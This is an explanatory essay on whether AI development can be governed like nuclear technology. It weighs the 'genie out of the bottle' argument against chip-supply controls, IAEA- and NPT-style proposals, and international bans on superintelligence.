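# Can AI development be governed like nuclear technology? The genie argument and the record of nuclear, cryptography and biotechnology controls

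## What it means to control a technology that cannot be un-invented

AI governance is the set of laws, treaties, company rules and technical measures meant to limit the harm artificial intelligence (AI) can do. Much of the debate about it relies on a comparison with nuclear technology. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 scholarly works that draw lessons for AI from the nuclear record. The comparison is also common outside universities. In February 2025 Chris Wright, the US energy secretary, called the race to build advanced AI "Manhattan Project 2", after the wartime programme that produced the first atomic bombs (*The Manhattan Project Mindset*, War on the Rocks). Sam Altman, who heads the AI company OpenAI, often answers questions about regulation by pointing to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks the peaceful use of nuclear technology,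 according to Minval Politika's Russian translation of a *Foreign Affairs* essay on the limits of the analogy. Others draw a bleaker lesson from the same history, that a technology cannot be un-invented once it exists.

### The genie

The usual picture for that lesson comes from a tale in the *One Thousand and One Nights*, in which a poor fisherman opens a copper jar and releases a jinni who threatens to kill him. In the first years after Hiroshima, American cartoonists drew the atomic bomb as a muscular genie escaping from its bottle. Broinowski's *The perfect genie* describes the publicity campaign that soon followed, in which the Atomic Energy Commission, the agency then in charge of US nuclear work, tried to replace the bad atom with a "good atom". Walt Disney's television film *Our Friend the Atom* (1957) was part of that campaign and presented the genie as a servant who could farm and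 heal as well as fight. In the original tale, the fisherman survives by tricking the jinni back into the jar, though people who use the saying today seldom mention this.

The investor Warren Buffett has applied the genie image to both nuclear weapons and AI. At his company's annual meeting in May 2024, he repeated that "we let a genie out of the bottle" with nuclear weapons, and said he knew of no way to get it back in. Fox Business' *Warren Buffett compares AI to nuclear weapons, warns of scamming potential* gives the remark at length. The headline of Axios' *AI is a genie that "scares the hell out of me"* (2024) applies his fear to AI, but he was describing nuclear weapons in that sentence. He was milder about AI that day, saying that it was "part way out of the bottle", as Quartz reported, and that somebody was going to build it. Two years later he had dropped the qualification. *Warren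 Buffett's AI caution foresaw growing dichotomy in its development* (2026) quotes him telling CNBC that Columbus could always have turned round and gone home, "but the genie is out of the bottle".

Even if a technology cannot be un-invented, it can still be controlled. Un-inventing a technology would mean losing it, so that anyone who wanted it would have to invent it again. Control is broader. A government may change who can build a technology, how fast, in what form, or for what use, while the technology continues to exist. This kind of control can be called "steering".

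The fact that a technology cannot be un-invented does not by itself mean that it cannot be steered. That conclusion also requires that anyone who knows how to make the technology can make it, keep it and use it as they like. This is about right for a cake but plainly false for a passenger jet, since engineers all over the world know how jets work and only a handful of companies build them. Buffett's remark that somebody was going to build AI rests instead on the argument that if one company or country holds back, a competitor will go ahead. That may well be true, but it leaves open who goes ahead, when, and under what rules.

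Whether governments *ought* to control AI is a separate dispute from whether they can. Satell (2026) notes in *Can Artificial Intelligence Be Governed—Or Will It Govern Us?* that the technology investor Marc Andreessen implied in his *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* that regulating AI was a form of murder. Someone who believes that presumably thinks regulation would slow AI down.

### What a government may try to control

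Governments have four different things to aim at: knowledge, the ability to build, possession and use.

An exam paper is a simple example of controlled knowledge. An education ministry keeps the questions secret until the morning of the exam. Once a pupil posts a photo of the paper online, the questions are no longer secret, and punishing the pupil cannot make them secret again.

A government can restrict the ability to make something without restricting the knowledge of how to make it. For example, pharmacies in many countries limit how much cold medicine containing pseudoephedrine a customer may buy, because home laboratories turn pseudoephedrine into methamphetamine. The recipe is not hard to find, but the limit makes large-scale production harder even for someone who knows the chemistry.

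Firearms laws usually control possession. A licensing law makes it an offence to keep a handgun without permission, whoever built the gun and whether or not the owner ever fires it. A drink-driving law, by contrast, controls only use. It lets people own cars and whisky but forbids them to drive drunk.

The genie saying fits the examination paper almost exactly but fits the other cases badly, because a government can tighten a purchase limit, a licensing rule or a traffic law years after the invention. How much control remains depends largely on how far knowledge alone will take a person who wants the technology. If it takes them nearly the whole way, as with the cake, a government that loses control of the knowledge loses almost all control of the technology. If they also need something scarce, bulky or easy to notice, the government can try to restrict that instead.

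### What counts as success

People also mean different things when they say that control "worked". Some mean a lasting ban, such as the one on leaded petrol. Any chemist can still look up the additive, but no country has sold the fuel for ordinary road cars since 2021. Such a ban is easiest to keep where a good substitute exists and nobody gains much by cheating, and most governments do not see nuclear weapons or AI that way.

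Others would settle for delay. A drug patent publishes the recipe but makes rival manufacturers wait, usually for about twenty years, before they may sell copies. Delay can be useful if people use the time, for instance, to build defences or learn how to run the technology safely. It is also the hardest result to measure, because nobody can observe when the technology would have spread without the control. Toby Ord, one of the scholars Hatz reviews, makes the general point that there are no direct counterfactuals in history.

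A government may instead accept that the technology will exist and restrict it to a few holders, as it does when it allows only licensed quarry firms to keep explosives. The obvious objection is that this is unfair. Hatz reports the complaint that a "club" of advanced states controlling the inputs to AI could deepen the divide between rich and poor countries, and critics have long said the same of the nuclear order.

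The remaining possibility is to make the technology's design or use safer. Seat belts, crash tests and speed limits reduced deaths per kilometre driven without restricting who could own a car. This kind of control succeeds if it reduces the harm from a given amount of use, regardless of how many people have the technology.

Many disputes about the nuclear record come from confusing these aims. Open Magazine's *The Genie that Doesn't Get Rebottled*, an opinion piece that followed President Biden's 2023 order on AI, argues that technology never goes back in the bottle: at first only the United States had the bomb, and now even North Korea has it. That is a fair criticism if the aim was a ban or an American monopoly. Someone who counts nine states with the bomb after eighty years may still call the controls a success. The two sides agree about North Korea but disagree about what the controls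 were for and how many states would have had the bomb without them. On the second question, the *Foreign Affairs* essay, in Minval Politika's version, warns that people who borrow from nuclear governance credit it with successes that remain in dispute.

Proposals for AI that take nuclear history as their model differ in the same way. Among the works in Hatz's review, Cullen O'Keefe's "Chips for Peace" would have a group of states restrict the inputs to advanced AI and share the benefits, which is mainly restriction to a few holders. Akash Wasil and colleagues borrow from the regulation of nuclear power stations and would require a developer to show that its work keeps certain risks below a preset limit, which is safer design. A reader could think one workable and the other hopeless, so "the nuclear model" is a poor name for both.

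### What a nuclear weapon requires

A nuclear weapon needs a design that brings enough fissile material together, fast enough, for a chain reaction to run before the device blows itself apart. The general principle has been public for decades. The scarce part is the fissile material, plutonium or highly enriched uranium, and no nuclear weapon works without it. Only about 0.7 per cent of natural uranium is uranium-235, the isotope that sustains the reaction, while weapons typically use uranium with about 90 per cent, so a state has to build plants that separate two nearly identical kinds of atom. Plutonium barely occurs in nature. Reactors produce it, and a chemical plant then has to extract it from the used fuel. Physics Today's *The Rise of Nuclear Fear* points out that uranium for warheads and for reactors comes from the same mines, which is one reason why a civilian nuclear programme can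 bring a country part of the way to a bomb. A state also needs people who can shape the metal, build the explosive and electronic parts to fine tolerances, and satisfy themselves that the weapon will go off. The warhead must be small and tough enough for an aircraft or missile to carry. In the American programme, Enrico Fermi's team ran the first self-sustaining chain reaction in Chicago on 2 December 1942, and the first test explosion followed on 16 July 1945. Most of the Manhattan Project's money went into plants for making fissile material, and only a small part into designing the bomb.

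### What a frontier model requires

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models of its time. To build one, a developer needs a design for the model and a procedure for training it. Researchers publish some of these methods, while companies keep others secret. The developer also needs an enormous amount of text, computer code and other data. In the main stage of training a language model, a program takes a passage, has the model predict the next fragment of a word, measures the error, and slightly adjusts the model's internal numbers to reduce it. The program does this trillions of times. Further training then prepares the model to answer questions and carry out tasks. All of this requires specialised chips to do the arithmetic, electricity to run and cool them, and skilled staff, who are scarce, to keep the process from going wrong.

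The word for the calculations is compute, and the unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, a single step of arithmetic such as one multiplication. A common rule of thumb puts the cost of the main training stage at

training compute ≈ 6 × (number of weights) × (number of word fragments in the data)

where the weights are the numbers that the model learns. The six comes from roughly two operations per weight to make each prediction and four to work out the correction. A model with 100 billion weights and 10 trillion fragments of text therefore takes about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. A chip that sustained 400 trillion operations a second would need some 475 years for this; ten thousand such chips, working together, would need between two and three weeks. That is why developers build data centres, and why the bills are so large. In June 2026 Buffett's own company put a further $10 billion into Alphabet,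 Google's parent, to help pay for AI infrastructure.

Training a model produces a file of weights. Anyone with that file and enough chips can run the model, which takes far fewer chips than training it did. Some developers publish the file as an open-weight model, which anyone may download. Nuclear technology has nothing quite like this. Someone who steals a kilogram of plutonium has only that kilogram, and the owner has lost it, whereas someone who copies the weights can make as many further copies as he likes and leaves the owner's file intact. War on the Rocks quotes two experts who find "no comparable analog" in the nuclear world to the public release of such a capability.

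Open Magazine's writer says that a bomb needs rare raw material, whereas something digital needs only ingenuity and access by stealth. That is nearly right about copying a finished model but wrong about training a new one at the frontier, which also requires chips. This is why so many of the scholars in Hatz's review see chips, which are physical objects from a concentrated supply chain, as the closest thing AI has to fissile material. Those scholars acknowledge that the comparison has limits. Chips emit no radiation and are harder to detect. The amount needed is also less certain. Physics sets a minimum quantity of fissile material for a weapon, but the compute needed to reach a given AI capability falls as algorithms improve, and nobody knows how far it can fall.

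### Three views

Some people argue that AI cannot be controlled because it is essentially mathematics and software, which anyone can copy and somebody will always develop, so laws restrain only those who obey them. Others argue that AI can be controlled as nuclear technology has been. In their view, governments can leave the knowledge in circulation and still limit the most dangerous systems by governing scarce physical inputs, restricting who holds those systems and checking that others follow the rules. A third group considers the nuclear comparison misleading because private companies build AI, it is used throughout the economy and its parts are harder to track than uranium. They argue that a policy copied from the nuclear record would therefore target the wrong things.

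## The view that AI cannot be controlled

People who believe that nobody can control AI usually rely on four arguments: nobody can recall knowledge once it is published, anyone can copy software at almost no cost, a country or company that holds back loses to a rival, and a model is mathematics, which law cannot restrict. Each argument could be right or wrong independently of the others, but people tend to treat them as one, as the investor Marc Andreessen did when he told *The New York Times* that open-source AI is "just math and code on the internet". He was describing a meeting with Biden administration officials, and his account of it is probably the best-known expression of the view.

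### Andreessen's account

Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who run a venture capital firm, met senior White House staff in Washington in May 2024. That November, Andreessen told the podcaster Joe Rogan that the officials wanted "full government control" of a small number of large AI companies, according to the transcript in Grabien's *Marc Andreessen on How the Biden Administration Wanted To Control AI*.

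He added the part about physics in December, when the journalist Bari Weiss interviewed him for The Free Press' *Marc Andreessen on AI, Tech, Censorship, and Dining with Trump*. He said he had told the officials he did not understand how the government could lock down the mathematics of AI, since universities everywhere teach it. By his account, they answered that the government had classified whole areas of physics during the Cold War and could do the same to the mathematics of AI. He told the story again in the *Times* in January 2025 (reprinted in Mind Matters' *Marc Andreessen on how Silicon Valley culture is changing*). In this version the officials said they would classify mathematics or AI "if we need to".

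Horowitz remembers the exchange a little differently. In The Innermost Loop's *A Conversation with Ben Horowitz*, recorded in February 2026, he says that he raised the objection himself and that the official replied, "Yes, we can do that", citing the nuclear physics of the 1940s. The partners' agreement on the gist is some evidence for it, but both are paraphrasing from memory and share an interest in keeping start-ups free of regulation. TechCrunch's *Why Marc Andreessen was ‘very scared’ after meeting with the Biden administration* (2024) noted that it was unclear whom Andreessen had met and how those people would recall the conversation. No official who was present appears to have given a public account.

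The nearest thing to an official reply is a description of the administration's general policy by Ben Buchanan, the White House adviser on AI, at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, on 9 December 2024. In the transcript, CSIS's *International AI Policy* (2024), he calls the policy a "light touch", says the government has "very little control" over what companies release, and stresses that safety testing is voluntary. His description is hard to reconcile with a plan to run the industry through two or three companies, though officials could still have given a harsher warning in private about a second term.

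Weiss also asked Sam Altman about the claim that there would be a few protected companies, of which his would presumably have been one. Fox Business' *ChatGPT CEO talks Elon Musk feud, criticizes Biden admin AI regulation* quotes him as replying, "I don't think it's true, I don't know what he's referencing." He added that he had been in meetings with the administration and other companies and had heard nothing of the kind. But Altman was not an official, and the question was not about physics.

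On 1 March 2026, David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, endorsed the story by responding "True" to a clip of the Weiss interview. Sacks had not served under Biden, so his endorsement adds no first-hand evidence. According to the conservative campaign group MRC Free Speech America, he added that Biden's AI staff had joined Anthropic, an AI company then in open dispute with the Trump administration. The group's article describes the clip as being about start-ups and large companies, and does not mention physics. Andreessen now sits on the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, according to CSIS's *Beyond P(doom)*.

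Even if Horowitz remembers the official's words exactly, the official was claiming a power to keep knowledge secret. The argument that control is futile is strongest against this kind of control.

### Published knowledge

Researchers have published the main methods for training AI models, and many thousands of people have learned them. No government can take that knowledge back, because none can find every copy of every paper or make those people forget what they learned.

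That point is hard to dispute, but Horowitz goes further and argues that secrecy fails even when a government imposes it from the start. He says the Soviet Union obtained the American bomb design "part for part", down to the trigger mechanism. He also wonders whether classification buried ideas that would have helped physics, which in his view has made startlingly little progress since Einstein and von Neumann. Both complaints can be right only if secrecy kept ideas from honest physicists but not from spies. That is possible, but Horowitz says he does not know what remains classified.

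To get from "nobody can recall the knowledge" to "nobody can control AI", the argument needs a further premise, that knowledge is enough to build the thing. A famous piece of published AI research suggests otherwise. In 2020 a team at OpenAI that included Dario Amodei, later a founder of Anthropic, published what researchers call scaling laws. The team trained language models of many sizes and measured how badly each predicted the next fragment of text. When neither data nor model size held the training back, the error followed a simple curve:

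error ∝ compute^(−0.05)

Ten times the compute therefore reduces the error by about 11 per cent (10^(−0.05) ≈ 0.89). Anyone can read this formula, but using it to build a better model takes ten times as many chips, or the same chips running for ten times as long.

In ChinaTalk's *Ben Buchanan on AI and Cyber*, an interview from late 2025, Buchanan says that the scaling laws helped convince him and others that computing power was what mattered, and that they spent 2021 and 2022 getting export controls on chips into place. Whatever Andreessen was told about classifying mathematics, the administration's main restriction on AI applied to hardware rather than research papers.

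A defender of the argument can reply that better methods keep lowering the compute needed for a given capability, and that if this continues long enough, an ordinary company or a determined amateur will be able to do what only a few laboratories can do today. This is a serious objection to controlling any fixed level of capability, but a weaker one to controlling the frontier, because the laboratories with the most chips can use the better methods too.

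### Copying

A model's weights are as easy to copy as any other file, and nobody can find and delete every copy, so once the weights are in circulation, no government can decide who has the model.

Afina and Lewis (2023), in *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI*, an article for the London think tank Chatham House, argue that routine inspections can expose secret nuclear work because plutonium and highly enriched uranium leave measurable traces, but software leaves no comparable traces. They conclude that AI is difficult, "if not impossible", to contain, especially as more developers publish their models.

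In a transcript on Coinlive, Andreessen says that the Chinese company DeepSeek's release of a powerful open-weight model in January 2025 all but guarantees that the regulators and governments who want to restrict AI will fail. He also credits the release with a thirtyfold cut in the cost of machine reasoning. He is right that no government can now withdraw that model. But his conclusion also covers models that nobody has yet released, and for those he has to assume that the weights will get out, and that they will get out soon enough to matter.

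Some evidence supports this view. In 2023 Meta offered the weights of its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and within about a week the weights were on the open internet. But every new model starts as a file on one developer's machines, and the developer decides whether to publish it. The investor Vinod Khosla made this point during a public quarrel in 2024 by asking, "Would you open source the Manhattan Project?" (Confino, 2024, *Elon Musk, Marc Andreessen, and other tech billionaires bicker*). If the most capable models stay closed and the open ones trail behind them, outsiders can copy only models that are no longer at the frontier.

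Governments have some influence over AI models before release. In July 2026 Altman said that OpenAI had made "many changes" during talks with the Trump administration before going ahead with a release, though he did not say what they were (Smillie, *Altman says OpenAI made ‘many changes’ during talks with U.S*, 2026). In September the administration was reviewing OpenAI's next model, Astra, the first that the company rated "critical" for its hacking ability. Altman called the review a "productive process" (Axios, *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances*, 2026). The review was voluntary, so it is evidence of what a government can get from a willing company but provides little evidence about an unwilling one.

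Afina and Lewis accept the copying argument, but they do not think it makes regulation pointless either. They suggest a system like the American one for approving medicines, in which developers would launch products in stages and submit to audits. A pirated copy would escape that process, but hospitals and banks would have good reason not to use one.

### Rivals

Andreessen said that his conversations about AI policy in Washington change once somebody brings up China, according to Fortune's *Marc Andreessen says his A.I. policy conversations* (2023). China matters to the argument because, if AI brings military and commercial power and a rival will develop it regardless, a country that restrains itself gives up that power without preventing AI's development.

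A simple example shows how strong this reasoning can be. Suppose two countries each choose whether to race or hold back, and each ranks the four possible outcomes from 4 (best) to 1 (worst). A country gets 4 if it races alone, 3 if both hold back, 2 if both race, and 1 if it holds back alone. Racing earns a country 2 instead of 1 if the other races, and 4 instead of 3 if the other holds back. Each country therefore does better by racing whatever the other does, so both end up with 2 when both could have had 3. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

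The conclusion depends on a premise that people seldom state, that the rivals cannot make and enforce an agreement. If each can detect and punish cheating, so that racing alone is worth 2 rather than 4, the best reply to a rival who holds back is to hold back too. The same is true without punishment if a country that races alone runs a large enough risk of causing a disaster for itself. Both countries may still race because neither is sure the other will hold back, but inspection may be able to reduce that doubt.

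Rivalry is also a reason to impose controls. The people behind the American restrictions on chip sales were worried about China and wanted to slow it down. A government that fears losing is reluctant to restrict its own companies but keen to restrict those of other countries.

Allan Dafoe, a political scientist, turned the argument from rivalry into a general theory in his 2015 article *On Technological Determinism*. Technological determinism is the idea that technology develops along a path that people do little to choose, and that it shapes society more than society shapes it. Scholars mostly use the term pejoratively, but Dafoe wanted to defend what was right in the idea. He proposed a mechanism he called military–economic adaptationism. Societies adopt different technologies and ways of organising themselves around them. Those whose choices make them richer or stronger tend to expand,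 and others copy them or lose ground. Over a long enough period, the technologies that make societies powerful spread, whether or not anyone wants to live with them.

Buchanan's favourite warning is that America may invent advanced AI and another country may learn to fight with it. Britain and France invented the tank during the First World War, he told ChinaTalk, but Germany worked out how to use it and overran much of Europe at the start of the Second.

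Dafoe's more fatalistic admirers tend to leave out the limits of his theory. The selection it describes works over decades and across many states, so people in a single laboratory or ministry can still make real choices. It also depends on how fierce the competition is. The rulers of Tokugawa Japan, who faced little threat from abroad, tightly controlled gunmaking for some two centuries, but the policy became untenable when Western warships arrived in the 1850s. In Dafoe's terms, an agreement between rivals would relax the competition that drives the selection. His theory explains why such agreements are hard to keep, but it does not show that they are impossible.

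The philosopher Nick Bostrom makes a broader claim, the technological completion conjecture. It holds that unless scientific and technological work effectively stops, humanity will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide, because many people will try many routes over a long time and only one needs to succeed. If the conjecture is true, a permanent worldwide ban on advanced AI would fail as long as research continued.

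But the conjecture does not specify when technologies will arrive, which will come first, or whether one government or a billion people will have them. A policy of steering tries to change those things. Bostrom has long argued for such a policy, by delaying dangerous technologies and speeding up those that protect against them. In a later paper he compares invention to drawing balls from an urn with no way of putting them back, and considers what governments might do if one of the balls could destroy civilisation. His answer, which includes intrusive policing and much stronger global government, is alarming, but it suggests that he does not think control is impossible.

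Buchanan also defends delay, provided the time is used well. He says the American lead in chips "buys us time", and that a country that wastes that time gets "zero points".

### Mathematics

Horowitz says he told the official, "At the core, AI is math." By this reasoning, a government that regulates models is "outlawing math in some way", either by forbidding parts of it or by saying that people "can't do enough math". The argument is that a model is mathematics and law cannot restrict mathematics, so law cannot restrict a model.

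The first step is reasonable, since a model turns its input into an answer through an enormous number of multiplications and additions. The same is true of much else in a computer. A film on a streaming service is a long string of numbers, and copyright law still applies to it. The argument depends on the second step, the claim that "law cannot restrict mathematics", which can mean three different things.

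The claim that AI cannot be controlled may mean that no law can change a theorem. In 1897 the lower house of the Indiana legislature passed a bill that implied a wrong value for pi. The state senate shelved it, but enacting it would not have changed pi. In this sense the claim is true, but it has no bearing on AI policy, because nobody proposes to change mathematical facts by law.

It may instead mean that governments have no right to forbid anyone to publish a theorem. Whether this is true depends on the country and its courts. In the United States, judges have had to decide how far computer code counts as speech, and the government classified parts of nuclear physics. Even if the claim is right and extends to model weights, a right to publish would not give a company the right to run a data centre without a permit, or to sell medical advice from an untested model.

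Or it may mean that the law cannot stop people *using* a theorem. This claim about enforcement is often false. Compound interest is mathematics, but many countries cap the interest lenders may charge. Since December 2012, the European Union has barred insurers from charging men and women different premiums on new policies, however good the statistics behind the difference. Such rules work because lenders and insurers have offices, accounts and something to lose. They would work much less well against a person running a downloaded model on a laptop at home, whom the authorities could not easily detect.

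Training a frontier model takes far more calculation than a laptop can do. Horowitz's complaint that the government might say people "can't do enough math" describes a limit on the amount of calculation. That amount is the easiest part of mathematics to regulate, because calculation on the scale of a frontier model needs a data centre.

People find the slogan persuasive because they accept it about theorems and then assume it is just as certain about the use of theorems. Whether it holds for use depends on who is doing the calculating and how much they do.

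### Collingridge's dilemma

Someone who rejects all four arguments could still doubt that governments will control AI in practice, because governments may never find the right moment to act. David Collingridge described this difficulty in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, a government could change its course cheaply, but nobody yet knows what harm it will do. By the time the harm is clear, industries and habits have grown up around the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive.

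The early half of the dilemma comes up in *The Government Knows A.G.I. Is Coming*, the journalist Ezra Klein's interview with Buchanan (Klein, 2025). Klein complains that people in AI policy say perhaps the most transformative technology in history is two or three years away, but become vague when he asks what to do about it. He brings up Andreessen's attacks and wonders whether the two sides are arguing about any actual policy. Buchanan answers that someone can consistently expect the technology soon and still lack a "14-point plan", because a government should understand what it is doing before it acts. He makes an exception for chip controls, which he thinks were worth having early under almost any forecast.

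AI may become entrenched before the forecasts improve. At the CSIS event in December 2024, Buchanan's host, Gregory Allen, said that Microsoft, Google, OpenAI and Amazon together planned to spend $300 billion on data centres and energy for AI in 2025 alone. Companies that have spent that much will fight rules that threaten their returns, and so will customers who depend on their products.

Entrenchment makes control harder but not impossible. Refiners began adding lead to petrol in the 1920s and built an industry around it. Leaded petrol for cars was phased out about a century later, after it had done a great deal of damage. Collingridge advised governments to prefer choices that they could easily correct later, rather than give up on control. For AI, this would be a reason to let a developer sell access to a new model for some time before it publishes the weights, because the developer can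 switch off access if the model proves dangerous but cannot recall weights that people have downloaded.

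## The view that AI can be controlled as nuclear technology has been

People who think governments can control AI mostly accept that nobody can take back published research. They reply that nobody could take back nuclear physics either, yet only nine states have nuclear weapons. They attribute this to the difficulty of getting fissile material and to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968, under which nearly all other governments have promised not to acquire nuclear weapons and to let inspectors check their nuclear material.

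Proponents of this view apply the reasoning behind nuclear controls to the advanced chips used to train frontier models. Very few companies can make these chips, so whoever controls the supply can decide who trains such models, and on what conditions, even while the research stays public.

### The scarce input

The Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90 per cent of advanced AI chips, as O'Keefe notes in *Chips for Peace* (2024), and it depends on machines that only ASML, a Dutch company, knows how to build. The United States and its democratic allies account for more than 90 per cent of the value of the supply chain.

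Belfield (2025), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, argues that AI chips are easier to control than nuclear equipment. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, a club of exporting states, keeps a list of goods with both civilian and military uses. Each item on the list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while many steps in making an AI chip have between one and three. The controls Belfield proposes would cover about one in 400,000 chips, and would not affect those in phones or washing machines.

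He expects frontier models to become even harder for most companies to build. OpenAI trained GPT-4 with about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, ten thousand times as much as it used for GPT-2. Another jump of that size, which he thinks is possible by 2030, would take tens of millions of Nvidia H100-class chips and 5 gigawatts of electricity. He says a city of a million people uses that much power. The few companies that could pay for this could not easily hide it, so a regulator would have perhaps five to ten firms to watch.

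Unlike highly enriched uranium, which lasts almost indefinitely, AI chips also go out of date within a few years. This helps whoever controls the supply of chips, because a country that is cut off soon falls behind even if it has a stockpile. The advantage is smaller for dangerous capabilities that are no longer at the frontier, because old chips still work.

Belfield acknowledges that the whole case assumes the best models will keep needing enormous amounts of computing power. He thinks his proposals would lose much of their appeal if extra computing power stopped producing better models, or if developers found much more efficient methods or learned to spread training over many small sites.

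### Inspectors, and a reason to let them in

In OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (May 2023), Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, three of the company's founders, wrote that the world would probably need "something like an IAEA" for superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any person. They proposed that an international authority oversee any project above a certain level of capability or computing power. The authority could inspect systems, demand audits, test compliance with safety standards and restrict the release of systems. Tracking chips and electricity use would help it find these projects. Smaller developers, including open-source ones, would not need licences. Before any international body existed, companies could adopt such rules voluntarily, and individual countries could then impose them.

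The three did not explain what a country would gain by joining or what would happen to one that refused. They preferred inspection to a ban because they thought stopping superintelligence would require "something like a global surveillance regime", and that even this might fail. An inspectorate would also have to find undeclared projects, but developers who can get permission have less reason to hide. Altman still favours a body of this kind, according to the 2026 *Foreign Affairs* essay that Minval translated.

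Belfield, who now works at Google DeepMind, would use access to chips to persuade countries to let the inspectors in. National laws would first require companies to notify their government before training a model above a threshold, initially about 10²⁶ FLOP. In time, companies would also have to show beforehand that the training was acceptably safe, protect the weights from theft and let independent experts test the model before release. An International AI Agency would turn these national rules into common standards and check that countries applied them. Under a separate Secure Chips Agreement, members would sell large quantities of the most advanced chips only to countries that met the standards.

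The last step comes from Article III of the NPT, which forbids members to export nuclear material, or the equipment for processing it, to countries that do not accept IAEA safeguards on it. Safeguards are the accounting and inspections the agency uses to check that nobody diverts the material to weapons. In Belfield's version, countries that comply can buy chips and share in the research and other benefits that the agency promotes. The others cannot accumulate enough chips to train a frontier model, but they can return to the market if they start to comply. Only the few places that dominate the supply chain (the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea) would have to agree at the start.

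Belfield concedes that such a rule would encourage smuggling and push excluded countries to build their own chip industries. Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, which buy many chips and had little regulation of frontier AI when he wrote, might resent it. He replies that American export controls already have these effects, and that his agreement would at least offer countries a way out of the controls. That way out may not be open to China, because Belfield thinks the agency would more likely consist of American allies without it. China, the main competitor of the United States, would then face no inspections and have a strong reason to make its own chips.

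O'Keefe, who once worked at OpenAI, offers more to countries that will never train a frontier model. He named his plan after "Atoms for Peace", President Eisenhower's 1953 speech proposing to share the peaceful uses of nuclear energy. Members would regulate frontier AI at home and keep chips, large amounts of cloud computing and the weights of high-risk models away from non-members. Members that profited most from AI would have to share the proceeds, for example through cheap access to models, computing capacity set aside for poorer members, or cash. A member that broke the rules would risk being expelled and losing access to hardware and software.

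Sharing chips and model weights could undermine control because, as O'Keefe recognises, a country might accept them, then leave the agreement and keep them. Providing access to a model on someone else's servers avoids that problem, since the owner can switch it off, but a government that wants independence may see little value in access it could lose.

O'Keefe also acknowledges that AI chips have far more harmless uses than highly enriched uranium, so restricting them means giving up more benefits. Nuclear inspections took decades to develop, and nobody yet knows whether inspectors can check how chips are used at a price governments would accept. He thinks his plan works best while private companies build most frontier models, because a government may be more lenient with its own military than with a company. If China succeeds in making its own advanced chips, the members will have to let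 it join or the plan will weaken.

### Who has to accept limits

The NPT let five states keep their nuclear weapons and barred its other members from acquiring them. Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024), in *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence*, take this unequal treatment as the starting point of a model they call "NPT+".

A small group of powerful states would keep developing the most advanced AI and agree on norms for its use. They would deny the technology to everyone else, by treaty or through export controls. As compensation, the excluded countries would get some of its economic benefits, for instance by using models over the internet without having the models' weights.

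Controlling the spread of technology between countries would spare powerful states from letting inspectors into their own laboratories, which they have always been reluctant to do. They would also have less to fear from cheating, because the tenth country to get a nuclear weapon changes the balance of power much less than the first. Tracking goods across borders is also less intrusive than monitoring what people do with them at home. The drawback is a lasting division between countries that have the technology and countries that may only use it. Powerful states also tend to ignore violations by their allies.

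Whether NPT+ would make anyone safer depends on whether its members keep racing each other to build more powerful AI. Once the United States and the Soviet Union could each retaliate after a surprise attack, another thousand warheads gained them little, which helped them agree to cut their arsenals in the START treaties. The AI race might ease in the same way if developers learn to make safe systems and riskier ones offer only slightly more power. But if every new model offers a large advantage at some risk of disaster, the members will keep racing, and having fewer racers will only postpone the disaster. Emery-Xu and colleagues do not claim to know which will happen, and they think it is too soon to choose between NPT+, limits and inspections that apply to everyone, and an international monopoly.

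Andrea Miotti, who founded the campaign group ControlAI, would not trust a club with superintelligence. In a June 2026 essay for Persuasion, he argued that nobody knows how to keep control of such a system and that the only solution is an international ban. Under his proposal, the United States would forbid superintelligence at home and then seek an agreement with other countries. Members would monitor the chip supply and data centres, which are large enough to see from space. The Federation of American Scientists has already used free satellite images to follow the construction of a data centre in the United Arab Emirates. If a country outside the agreement tried to build superintelligence, members could respond with export controls, sanctions or shared intelligence.

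Miotti's agreement would benefit its members by stopping anyone from building AI that could kill them. It offers them no chips or money. That is enough for a government that shares his fear, but others would see only what they were giving up. He is encouraged that no country has exploded a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. However, states had already built those weapons and refrained from using them, whereas his agreement would have to stop states from building the AI in the first place.

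The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian group that has warned about superintelligence for more than two decades, drafted an agreement in 2025 under which the United States and China would lead a coalition to limit the size of training runs and track chips to enforce the limit. A related text, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, cites the NPT and START as precedents and notes that START took nine years of intermittent negotiation. The aim stated in its preamble is to prevent superintelligence "under present conditions", so the ban could be lifted later.

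MIRI's proposal would also forbid some research, because more efficient methods would otherwise weaken the limit on computing power. This is awkward for anyone whose reason for liking the chip argument is that it leaves knowledge unrestricted. Miotti also worries about more efficient methods and thinks that within a few years the necessary equipment could be too small for anyone to monitor.

### What the proposals copy

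Altman and Belfield want to copy the IAEA, and Belfield also wants to copy the NPT's rule on exports. O'Keefe says his proposal is only loosely based on the two. He mainly uses the reasoning behind them, that whoever controls an essential input can set conditions for its use. Miotti applies that reasoning to keeping superintelligence out of everyone's hands, whereas the NPT let five states keep nuclear weapons.

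In the literature that Hatz reviews, most works that discuss an IAEA for AI stress how poorly the model fits, and many conclude that no existing body should serve as the template. The most common objection is that inspectors can count uranium but not software. Belfield accepts that a finished AI model is intangible, but points out that training one requires a huge building full of expensive equipment. Inspectors would therefore concentrate on training, much as they watch uranium enrichment plants.

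The two kinds of borrowing fail for different reasons. If the IAEA proved too slow or too weak to serve as a model, O'Keefe could design a different body and keep the rest of his plan. But all of these proposals would be in serious trouble, however good their inspectors were, if somebody learned to train a frontier model on a few hundred ordinary chips.

Politics has also changed since some of these proposals were written. O'Keefe's plan, Belfield's plan and NPT+ date from 2024, and MIRI's proposal from 2025, though Altman and Miotti were still making their cases in 2026. Belfield finished his paper in September 2024 and released it in July 2025. By then President Trump had revoked Biden's order on AI, one of the national regimes Belfield had hoped to build on.

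### Technologies that people left alone

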